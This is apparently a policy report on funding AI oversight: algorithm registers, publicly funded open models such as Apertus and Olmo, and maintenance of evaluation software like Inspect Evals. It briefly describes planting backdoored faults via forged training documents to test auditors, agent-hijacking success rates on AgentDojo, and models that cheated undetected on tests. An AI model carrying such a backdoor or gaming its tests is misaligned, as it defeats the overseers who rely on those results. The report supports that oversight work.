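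Critics can reasonably call registers paperwork, since filling in a poor entry takes time that the same officials could use to test the system. They often get no extra money for this work. When the Dutch justice ministry set out to complete its entries, the minister said the work required considerable effort across dozens of organisations, with no additional funds. Gemeente.nu reports that municipalities often don't know about the Dutch government's wider guidance on algorithms, or find it too complex.

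A register can also be slow to cover the systems that matter most. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, algorithms contributed to parents being falsely suspected of fraud. Yet the finance ministry planned for the tax and customs services to register their eligible algorithms in 2025 and the benefits office only in 2026, according to a letter on Officiële Bekendmakingen.

To answer the critics, defenders would need cases in which an entry led someone to correct, investigate or withdraw a system. The studies above mostly measure whether entries are complete and consistent, not what happened after someone read them. The effects they document are more modest. Parliament complained about specific gaps in the Dutch register, and ministries responded with deadlines. Researchers used public data from the platforms to show that the companies' own figures conflict. In both cases the register helped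 people find faults in the reporting, which is a step towards finding faults in the systems.

The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* says that in March 2026 the UK analysed how well its records increase public understanding and trust. For overseers, trust is the wrong measure, because a good record of a bad tool ought to reduce it. It would be more useful to track how often a regulator, auditor or journalist requested a document because of an entry, and what changed as a result. Every overseer that uses a register could do this with almost no effort.

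Until there is better evidence, governments should put most of their effort into the entries with the greatest consequences. In the Dutch register, the 694 high-risk and impactful entries should each have a named contact, a completed impact assessment and a yearly check by someone outside the organisation. A few lines each could be enough for the 757 "other" entries.

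## Using publicly funded models and computing power

Overseers can find a system through a register entry, but a company often controls access to the model inside it. A few publicly funded projects have released fully open models, which overseers can use in ways that companies rarely allow with their own models. But these public models are much weaker than the commercial ones that most need checking, and training them takes computing power that overseers could also use.

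### What an open model allows

| Use | Company's interface | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace an answer to the training data | No | No | Yes |
| Plant a fault and see whether auditors find it | Only if the company offers further training | Yes, through further training | Yes, including in the original training data |
| Score confidential material in-house | No | Yes | Yes |
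| Repeat a test years later on the same model | Only while the company keeps the model | Yes | Yes |

To trace a model's answer, an overseer searches the training data for long phrases from the answer. Suppose a model claims that a court fined a named builder for fraud. If a phrase from that claim appears in 40 copies of one news article, the overseer can check whether the article was wrong. If the phrase appears nowhere, the model may have made the claim up, though the source could have used different words. A match doesn't prove that a document led to the answer, because a common phrase can occur in thousands of documents that had little effect on it.

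Training records can also show where a model is likely to be weak. According to *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the developers of this European model discarded non-English web pages that contained curly brackets or the word "javascript". An auditor would therefore expect gaps in what the model learned about web programming from non-English pages, and could test for them first.

Researchers can test auditors by planting faults in models. Suppose they train ten copies of a small model and slip forged documents into the training data of five, so that those five give dangerous advice whenever a question contains a certain phrase. An auditor who knows that five copies are faulty picks out five and gets four right. Guessing would do at least this well about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence that the audit method works. If there were 20 copies, ten of them faulty, and the auditor got eight of the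 ten right, guessing would do at least this well only about 1 per cent of the time.

Training so many copies is expensive, but researchers can save money by restarting from published snapshots. Olmo 3 includes these snapshots, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post by a member of the model's team. The method's main weakness is that real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, especially in larger models.

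An overseer can run a publicly funded model on its own machines to process confidential material. The Swiss canton of Ticino already does something similar, using Apertus, Switzerland's public model, to translate sensitive government documents without a commercial supplier, according to the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS, 2026). Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, built a watchdog tool on Apertus that searches years of cantonal parliament transcripts for conflicts between what politicians said and what they later did.

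Repeating a test years later requires an unchanged model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that providers can't change or withdraw an open-weight model once someone is using it. The overseer still has to keep its own copy of the model.

Only tracing requires a fully open model. For the other three uses, an overseer can choose a stronger commercial model with open weights, so the case for public models is narrower than their supporters sometimes suggest.

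### Three public projects

| | Apertus | Olmo | OpenEuroLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Two Swiss universities (ETH Zurich and EPFL) and CSCS | Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US non-profit | 20 European research institutions, companies and computing centres |
| Main funding | CSCS, the ETH Board and partners such as Swisscom | Philanthropy, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia | EU co-funding and public computing time |
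| Known scale of support | Over 10 million GPU hours | $152 million for a wider project | Over 10 million GPU hours |
| Size | 8 and 70 billion parameters | 7 and 32 billion | 2 billion in tests; 8 billion planned |
| Openness | Weights, data and code | Weights, data and code | The same, as a goal |
| Latest main release | Version 1.5, July 2026 | Version 3.1, December 2025 | First models due July 2026 |

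A GPU hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip used to train most AI models. The Swiss figure, which also covers research on other models, comes from Swisscom (2025), the telecoms company that helped fund Apertus. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, 10 million GPU hours would be worth $20 million.

The NSF and Nvidia jointly awarded Ai2 the $152 million for open AI infrastructure for science (Ai2, 2025), so it isn't the cost of a single Olmo model. Ai2 has also worked with Google to offer Olmo on Google's cloud service. Nvidia and Google both have a large stake in the AI industry, but open data and code make it harder for a funder to influence a model unnoticed.

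OpenEuroLLM is at an earlier stage. According to Tübingen AI Center's *OpenEuroLLM*, the project trained a range of small models to find the best mix of languages, and will need more computing power than the EU has granted. The project's *OELLM's Deliverables* set 31 July 2026 as the date for the first models and dataset, but it is unclear whether the project met it.

The European Commission's translation department also released the EU Institutional LLM in July 2026. Slator reports that it builds on Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. The department can document the data it added but not the data Mistral used, so auditors can trace only part of the model's training data.

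### An outside check of Apertus

Full openness doesn't guarantee good documentation. In *Apertus v1.5*, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, gives the public summary of Apertus 1.5's training data 54 per cent (grade C) for transparency and 61 per cent (C+) for usefulness. One concern was that the summary mentions web crawlers, the programs that collect pages, but doesn't explain how the developers used them.

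By contrast, Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* gives the first version of Apertus 89 out of 100, tied with Olmo 3 for the highest score. Both models get 16 of 18 possible points, losing two because anyone who reuses their training data must credit its source. Artificial Analysis records what the developers released, while the Dublin group examined whether a reader could understand it from the summary. A journalist or a small regulator may depend on that summary, although an engineer can work with the data itself.

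This audit shows that outsiders can hold a public project to account, and the group also published suggestions for improving the summary. Because the group audited documents, its findings don't show that openness helps anyone find dangerous behaviour.

### The lag of open-weight models

An overseer's own model is most useful if it behaves like the models people actually use. In 2026, several measurements compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, which users can reach only through a company's service:

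| Measurement | Published | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capabilities | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, cyber capabilities | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, bases its general estimate on an index that combines many tests. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on this index, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the general estimate of four months may make the gap sound smaller than it is. The newer figures in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* are closer to seven months, but they cover particular skills and don't prove that the overall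 gap has grown.

UK AISI gave models 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on a company network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. In AISI's internal tests of models from most of 2025, open-weight models lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months.

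However, these comparisons leave out the most recent jump in cyber capability. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest gains AISI had ever recorded, and AISI says it can't predict from its results whether open-weight models will match them. US CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models.

Public tests may overstate how well open-weight models perform. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public ones underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also acknowledges that private testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which may worsen the models' performance and make the gap look larger than it is.

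Most of the leading open-weight models are also commercial. Epoch AI's list includes GLM from Z.ai, Kimi from Moonshot AI, DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen. Overseers can download them, but each company decides whether to release the next version. The lag figures above don't cover Apertus or Olmo.

### How the public models compare

Public models are probably much further behind. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best US models when it came out (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). In the same article, his colleague says version 1.5 has improved but still trails other open-weight models as an agent. The two-year figure is one expert's estimate, but his company has little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of a model it recommends to clients.

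There are few direct comparisons. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus 70B 2509* reports average scores on six tests of language and common sense:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 67.5% |
| Apertus, 8 billion parameters | 65.8% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 64.0% |

The larger Apertus has almost nine times as many parameters as the smaller one but scores only 1.7 points higher, so these tests are poor at separating strong models from weak ones. The developers also chose the tests, and OLMo 2 is an old version.

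The EuroLLM team later ran newer models under one protocol, without letting them reason at length before answering. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Olmo 3.1 with 32 billion parameters scored 80.1 per cent and EuroLLM-22B scored 69.8. The first Apertus scored 67.9, the lowest of the three, although it was the largest with 70 billion parameters. Its different aims may partly explain this. About 40 per cent of its training data is in languages other than English, and its developers left out data that they could not use openly. An overseer checking documents in Romansh might still prefer Apertus to Olmo.

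A public model can be good enough for an overseer's own tools. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested Apertus in a search tool that answers citizens' questions. It found that version 1.5 followed instructions better and more readily declined to answer when it lacked information, but still made too many claims that its sources didn't support. Liip had not used Apertus for clients. A regulator using a model to summarise evidence should be at least as cautious, because an unsupported claim could end up in a legal decision.

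### Who gets the computing power

An overseer that wants to test a large open-weight model has to host it or pay someone else to. The table uses the same rule of thumb as for the Playbook's Scale layer, one byte of memory per parameter and 80 gigabytes per processor:

| Model | Parameters | Minimum number of processors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 32 billion | 1 |
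| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 1, with little memory to spare |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7 trillion | 22 |

Large models don't always perform much better than small ones. The programmer Simon Willison noted in August 2026 that the small Qwen model scored one point below GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on a general index. A regulator could therefore run a capable assistant on one processor. But testing Qwen's model can't replace testing DeepSeek's, because the two may have different faults.

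Renting is cheap for occasional tests. At the developers' advertised prices, UK AISI estimates that one long simulated cyber attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for two of Anthropic's closed models. But renting requires sending the test to someone else's computers, so it doesn't suit tests that use secret questions or case files.

Public supercomputers could provide computing power for overseeing AI, but they mainly serve researchers. Isambard-AI, a government-funded machine at the University of Bristol, is part of a national programme that gives computing time to researchers and companies who apply with a project. UK AISI has priority access to the programme. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began in 2024 as a pilot led by the NSF, in which federal agencies and companies contribute computing power for US researchers and teachers.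 An academic auditor can apply but has to compete with scientists from many other fields, and a regulator would probably need a university partner.

It is hard to say how much of either scheme goes to oversight. A project on why models leak personal data, for example, can help both developers and auditors, and an AI institute's priority access isn't a fixed number of hours.

The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) now runs Apertus 1.5 as an online service, but only for its own users and Swiss academics. The non-profit Public AI offers the model to everyone else, according to its *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). Public AI's service helps watchdogs that lack the hardware to run the model themselves, as long as the material isn't confidential.

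### Instruments or industrial policy

Supporters see public models as tools for independent research. In a July 2026 essay, Ai2 called fully open models essential to independent scrutiny. Researchers can't test a method for tracing a model's answers to its training data unless they have that data, and no leading company publishes all of its data. Small models are adequate for much of this work.

Ai2 also describes a design called FlexOlmo, which lets organisations train separate parts of a model on their own data and combine the parts later without sharing the data. A Danish project is building on it to bring together national expertise while keeping sensitive data separate. Regulators could try this approach with case files, although they would first have to check that nobody can extract confidential details from the combined model.

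Public models are not always fully independent of the models they might be used to check. EuroLLM's developers used Qwen models to write and grade some of its mathematics training data, and used answers from DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models to teach it to follow instructions. If an overseer used EuroLLM to grade Qwen's answers, both models might make the same mistakes. EuroLLM's documentation at least lets overseers identify this risk, which they might be unable to do if the grader were a closed model.

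Critics can reply that governments fund these models mainly as industrial policy. *OpenEuroLLM*, from the EU's Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform, lists uptake among European businesses and start-ups as an aim, and AI Sweden's *OpenEuroLLM takes the next step for European AI sovereignty* (2026) emphasises sovereignty and competitiveness. These goals are legitimate, but they favour broad, useful products over the small, deliberately faulty models that auditors need. OpenEuroLLM was also the first AI project to get strategic access to several of the EU's public supercomputers (OpenEuroLLM, 2025), and it used this access to build a model rather than check one.

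Public models do compete for computing power. Apertus uses a significant share of Switzerland's public supply, and Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, told Ibrahim that this allocation is debated. But cancelling a public model wouldn't automatically give overseers its budget, because the money often comes from research or industry programmes.

Attaching oversight to the grants would be better. Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on 22 processors around the clock for a year takes about 193,000 GPU hours, less than 2 per cent of the 10 million that OpenEuroLLM received. Real use would need some spare memory, and processors differ, but the rough figure suggests that governments could reserve enough time for several overseers to test a very large model together. Governments could also require publicly funded developers to release a few small models with documented planted faults, which would cost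 little and give every auditor the same practice material.

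## Paying for maintenance

A government can pay for a set of deliberately faulty models with one grant, but auditors will want to use those models for years, and someone has to keep their supporting software working. Evaluation frameworks, tests and registers have the same problem. In 2025 the people who maintain Inspect Evals, the shared collection of AI tests, had to ask private donors for money to keep their engineers.

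### What upkeep consists of

A test that worked last year can fail today even if nobody has touched its code. Inspect relies on 41 other software packages, according to UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), and their developers can change them at any time. Inspect's developers have ruled out four versions of one package, presumably because they caused problems. If each package had a 2 per cent chance each month of a change that breaks something in Inspect, the monthly chance of at least one such change would be 1 − 0.98⁴¹, or about 56 per cent.

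Tests built on Inspect also depend on their own packages and datasets. Some evaluations stopped working when Hugging Face released version 4.0.0 of its software. An update that changes a test's scores without crashing it is worse, because users may not notice.

Fixing a fault in a test creates more work, because the fix has to be checked too. Maintainers had to repeat their manual checks whenever someone changed a test's code, which Abbas and colleagues describe as a substantial burden. The checks matter because a small change in the scoring rule can reverse a result. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (Qin and Tong, 2026) gives an example from AgentDojo, which tests how often attackers can hijack an agent. By the published way of counting, attacks succeeded 20.8 per cent of the time against a Gemini model and 27.2 per cent against GPT-4o-mini. By another documented method, which Qin and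 Tong class as disputed, the figures for the same attacks were 32.0 and 19.7 per cent, which made Gemini look less safe than GPT-4o-mini. A Claude model came first by both methods.

A maintainer who changes such a rule should therefore recalculate the old results, but the evidence needed is usually missing. Qin and Tong tried to reconstruct published claims for 124 tests in Inspect Evals and had to stop in 110 cases, sometimes because nobody had kept the models' original answers or the grader's decisions. The 110 tests aren't necessarily faulty, but running them again produces a new result and can't confirm the old one. Keeping those records is also part of maintenance, and it is easy to leave out of a budget.

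Maintainers also have to review other people's changes, fix security flaws and answer users. Reviewing takes longer than one might expect because a tester may run the software with passwords for several companies' models, which a careless or malicious change could expose.

### Why new tools get the money

Funders can count and announce new tools, but successful maintenance mostly gives them nothing to announce, since the result is that a test still works. Maintenance also has no natural end date, so a funder who starts paying for it may find it awkward to stop. And anyone can benefit from a repair to open software without helping to pay for it.

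The descriptions of some large grants and contracts fit this pattern. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), donors gave about $38 million to a project for developing and deploying tests of dangerous capabilities, and about $17 million of that went to METR. UK AISI needed outside evaluations "to massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite", according to a notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the UK government's procurement site. Transluce, the non-profit that makes the transcript tool Docent, wanted to raise $11 million in a year. It planned to spend 60 per cent on expanding its research, including an infrastructure team and ten times as much computing power, and the plan had no separate category for maintaining existing tools.

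Some of that money will pay for upkeep, even if it is labeled as something else. There is also good reason to want new tests, because models learn to pass the old ones, and a test that every model passes is useless to an overseer, however well maintained. But this is also a reason to pay maintainers, because their job includes deciding which tests to retire, and each retirement saves work.

### The Inspect Evals appeal

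Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, has maintained Inspect Evals under contract to UK AISI since January 2025. In its funding appeal that autumn, it valued its work so far at about £110,000 and said it had often paid contractors out of its own budget.

The team had the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff and asked UK AISI to pay for 3. UK AISI instead cut the team to 1.2, citing its own budget constraints. The contract for September to November was worth about £53,000, but for the first time this had to include 20 per cent value-added tax, leaving about £44,000 for the work.

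The maintainers had promised to respond to proposed changes and bug reports within three days and to follow-up messages within 24 hours. They calculated that meeting those targets more than 80 per cent of the time would take at least 68 hours of software engineering, and they expected to have fewer than 45. The appeal gives no period for these figures, but they are almost certainly weekly, because 1.2 FTE at 37.5 hours a week is exactly 45 hours. The minimum of 68 hours is then about 1.8 FTE. That minimum left no room for growth or for the urgent requests that important users sometimes wanted answered within a day.

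Arcadia Impact asked for $50,000 on Manifund, a website where selected people give out donors' money. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave $10,000, and the AI researcher Neel Nanda gave the last $20,000. The grants raised the quarter's budget to about £90,000, enough for the equivalent of about three full-time staff, including managers. Private donors were therefore paying about 40 per cent of the cost of a collection that two governments use. Hobbhahn wrote that a large funder should support the project with hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and Nanda agreed that a larger funder should take over in the long term.

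Users reported many problems for the extra staff to fix. In June 2025 the maintainers interviewed more than a dozen people who work on evaluations, and in September they got detailed comments from six people at UK AISI and two at US CAISI. Some users didn't trust the tests and repeated the quality checks themselves. They had found tests that crashed, badly configured tools, and cases in which a model cheated and the test didn't detect it. Others struggled to run hundreds of copies of a test at once, or had to edit the source code to change a scorer or a sandbox.

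The appeal comes from an interested party, and its evidence is mixed. Arcadia Impact calls slow responses a significant problem for users, but the testimonials it collected praise the maintainers' speed. One contributor said the maintainers had reviewed five of his six changes (83 per cent) within three business days, just above their target. The team may have been coping before the cut and worried about what would follow it. The 68 hours also depend on response times the maintainers chose, so a funder could reasonably have asked whether a week would do for minor bugs.

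The complaints about quality are more convincing because they reflect badly on the maintainers' own product and match the faults that OpenAI later found in well-known tests. They also show that what UK AISI saved on maintainers went into staff time, both its own and US CAISI's, on checks that one team could have done for both.

### Growth and current funding

The workload has grown since then. Abbas and colleagues counted more than 70 evaluations in July 2025, Arcadia Impact counted more than 90 that September, and the collection had about 120 in May 2026. That is growth of about 70 per cent in ten months, which would be a lot of extra work for a team that hadn't grown. UK AISI gave a figure of more than 200 in June 2026, but it seems to count tasks rather than evaluations, so it probably isn't comparable.

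UK AISI seems to remain the main funder. In an undated forum comment, the project's head of technology and standards, who signs as Jay, says Arcadia Impact runs the collection under contract to UK AISI, with remote contractors as developers. He adds that the team was restructuring and that he didn't know whether it would be hiring. There seems to be no public figure for the project's 2026 budget, and no evidence that the large long-term funder Hobbhahn and Nanda hoped for has appeared.

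The maintainers also reduced their workload in May 2026, when they began listing new tests instead of hosting the code. They compare this with Helm, a tool for installing software on groups of computers, whose package collection also grew too large for one repository and became a searchable list of links. They don't give money as a reason, but the change moves much of the upkeep to the tests' authors, many of whom are researchers who will go on to other projects.

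Linking each listing to one fixed version protects users from unexpected changes, but corrections don't reach them until someone updates the listing. If the author has lost interest, the listed version gradually stops working as its dependencies change. The maintainers still look after the older tests in the main collection, which had a new release on 23 November 2026.

### Who looks after Inspect

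Inspect, the framework these tests run on, has a different team. Allaire led its development at UK AISI before he founded Meridian Labs, which Anthropic describes as an AI evaluation non-profit. Qin and Tong now credit Inspect to both UK AISI and Meridian Labs. UK AISI is still listed as the software package's author, and the code is still in a UK government account.

Meridian Labs is also responsible for several of the tools that surround Inspect, including *inspect-swe 0.3.2* (2026), which adds software engineering agents. PyPI, the site from which most programmers install Python software, lists ten Inspect packages under Allaire's account, including Inspect itself and Inspect Evals. Other people may be able to publish them too, but a framework that several governments rely on depends a lot on one person. There seems to be no public agreement on who would decide if UK AISI and Meridian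 Labs disagreed, or who would take over if one of them ran out of money. The licence does allow anyone to copy the code and continue developing it.

A newcomer would find it hard to take over maintaining Inspect because the work moves so fast. Inspect had about 115 releases in the year to 26 September 2026, more than two a week. UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists further tools from companies, non-profits and individual programmers, who all have to keep up with those releases.

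Some useful work has come from people without secure pay. The programmer Anthony Duong worked on Inspect and related projects for seven months, and the maintainers accepted 56 of his changes. Meridian Labs based two of its packages partly on his work. He had estimated that replacing his industry salary would take about $15,000 a month, or $105,000 for all seven. He received two grants of $10,000 and worked unpaid for five months while he looked for longer-term funding.

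### Heartbleed and xz

Serious flaws can go unnoticed in widely used software that has few maintainers. OpenSSL encrypts connections to a large share of the world's websites, but in April 2014 it had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. That month, researchers announced that it had contained a serious flaw, Heartbleed, for two years. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim it was much longer, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of data from the server's memory, sometimes including passwords.

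About a dozen technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, then promised $100,000 each a year for at least three years. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, managed the money and paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an outside audit of the code. The companies could easily have afforded this before the flaw became public.

The fault in xz, a compression program included in most versions of Linux, was deliberate. The program's maintainer, Lasse Collin, was unpaid. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful changes, while other accounts, probably part of the same plot, complained that he was slow to respond and urged him to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden back door, which could have let attackers into many of the world's servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft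 engineer, found it about five weeks later because logins were taking half a second longer than they should.

Since then, funders have put more money into maintainers themselves. In November 2024, the software company GitHub announced a $1.25 million fund that gives 125 projects $10,000 each, along with security training. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body that funds open software, began a fellowship that pays individual maintainers for their ongoing work. Both programmes reflect the fact that an exhausted maintainer is a security risk, though neither was only a response to xz, and $10,000 is a small sum for a project.

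AI overseers should take the xz case seriously, because an attacker who controlled Inspect could reach the computers of several AI institutes at once and might alter their results. Inspect Evals now accepts code changes only from people it has approved in advance. This would make an attack like Jia Tan's harder, but an attacker could still spend years earning trust, as Jia Tan did. Funders can help by paying people whose earlier work they know. Hobbhahn backed Duong partly because of Duong's record on other open-source projects.

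A group of institutes could pay one team to inspect a version each month and approve it for all of them. This would be better than having overseers wait before installing each new version to give other people time to find problems. The malicious versions of xz were public for about five weeks, so a short wait would not have helped, and a long one also delays security fixes.

### Ways to pay

| Model | Example | Amount | Duration | Who decides |
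|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government contract | UK AISI and Inspect Evals | £53,000 | Three months | UK AISI |
| Public agency | Sovereign Tech Agency | More than €23 million for about 60 projects by late 2024 | A fixed contract for agreed work | The agency, within Germany's federal budget |
| Small private grants | Donors on Manifund | $50,000 | One quarter | Individual donors |
| Philanthropic body | ROOST, which develops open online safety tools | More than $27 million | Four years | ROOST, with technology companies and foundations as backers |
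| Philanthropic body | Current AI, which funds AI in the public interest | $400 million at first, with a target of $2.5 billion | Five years for the target | Current AI, with governments, foundations and companies as backers |
| Member fees | The companies that paid for OpenSSL | $100,000 a year each | At least three years | The paying members |
| Company contribution | Anthropic and Petri | Software rather than a stated sum | No fixed period | The company, until it hands over control |

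The figures for ROOST and Current AI are the ones they announced at their launch in February 2025.

The advantage of a government contract is that the customer uses the product and can tell whether the work is good. The Inspect Evals contract was too short, because a team can't plan a year's repairs on a three-month budget and good engineers are likely to prefer a more secure job.

The Sovereign Tech Agency is the closest match to what overseers need, because it exists to support software that many people already use. It has paid an average of almost €400,000 per project, several times the top-up that Inspect Evals needed. But it would have to accept that AI tests are basic infrastructure, like encryption software. As a German agency, it might also hesitate to pay for a British institute's tools.

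ROOST and Current AI have much more money, but maintaining evaluation software is at most a small part of their purpose. Some of their backers also develop AI, including OpenAI and Google, which helped fund ROOST. This matters less for a tool that detects abusive content than for one that may produce embarrassing results about those companies' models.

Anthropic tried to avoid this conflict with Petri, a set of tests in which one model probes another for behaviour such as deception and a third scores the transcripts. Anthropic uses Petri on its own models, and UK AISI made it a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs so that people in and outside the industry will see the results as neutral. This is better than keeping control, but Anthropic's announcement mentions no money for upkeep, and Meridian Labs now has to maintain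 Petri as well as Inspect and Scout. A company that donates software should also pay for a few years of maintenance, without getting a say in how the tests change.

Transluce earns about 20 per cent of its funding and wants to turn this income into a sustainable business, with donations as a supplement for public-service work. Selling services can make a toolmaker less dependent on donors. But the users of Transluce's tool Docent include Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a toolmaker that earned most of its income from such companies would have a reason to build what they want first.

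Member fees would probably suit the Network best. They give the overseers control and spread the cost, though members would first have to agree not to free-ride.

### A five-year budget

The appeal makes it possible to estimate what proper upkeep would cost. If £90,000 pays for about 3.0 FTE for three months, one FTE costs about £120,000 a year. The illustrative budget below is for a collection of 120 tests, in constant prices:

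| Item | Per year | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing changes and fixing faults, 1.8 FTE | £216,000 | £1,080,000 |
| Lead engineer for quality and security, 0.7 FTE | £84,000 | £420,000 |
| Coordinating the work and answering users, 0.5 FTE | £60,000 | £300,000 |
| Rerunning part of every test four times a year, at $100 a time | £36,000 | £180,000 |
| Outside security reviews | £24,000 | £120,000 |
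| **Total** | **£420,000** | **£2,100,000** |

This is about 0.6 per cent of UK AISI's reported annual budget of £66 million. If the Network's ten members split it equally, each would pay £42,000 a year. It is also the cost of 3.5 full-time employees, so the shared team would pay for itself if it saved seven organisations half an employee's time each on repeated checks. But rerunning tests of agents could cost far more than $100 each time, and a growing collection would need more engineers.

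Suppose UK AISI keeps paying the 2025 rate of £53,000 a quarter, or £212,000 a year, and a donor covers the remaining £208,000 for one year only. The team hires people and meets its response times that year. In the second year, its budget falls to £212,000, which pays for less than 1.3 FTE after test runs and security reviews. That is close to the staffing level that led to the 2025 appeal. Even if almost all of that time goes to engineering, the team has only about 45 engineering hours a week.

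If 60 hours of work arrive each week and the team can do only 45, the backlog grows by 780 hours in a year. Some of those hours will be security repairs. If a new donor then restores capacity to 68 hours a week, the team will have 8 of them for old work and will need almost two years to clear the backlog. It will probably take longer, because replacements for the people who left have to learn the code.

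The same £208,000 would do more good if it were spread over five years at £41,600 a year. That would pay for about a third of an engineer, which is not enough, but the team could plan around it and wouldn't have to hire people and then lose them. UK AISI could improve its funding most by extending its contract from three months to several years and promising a year's notice before any cut. The maintainers could then look for another funder or retire the least useful tests before their engineers left.
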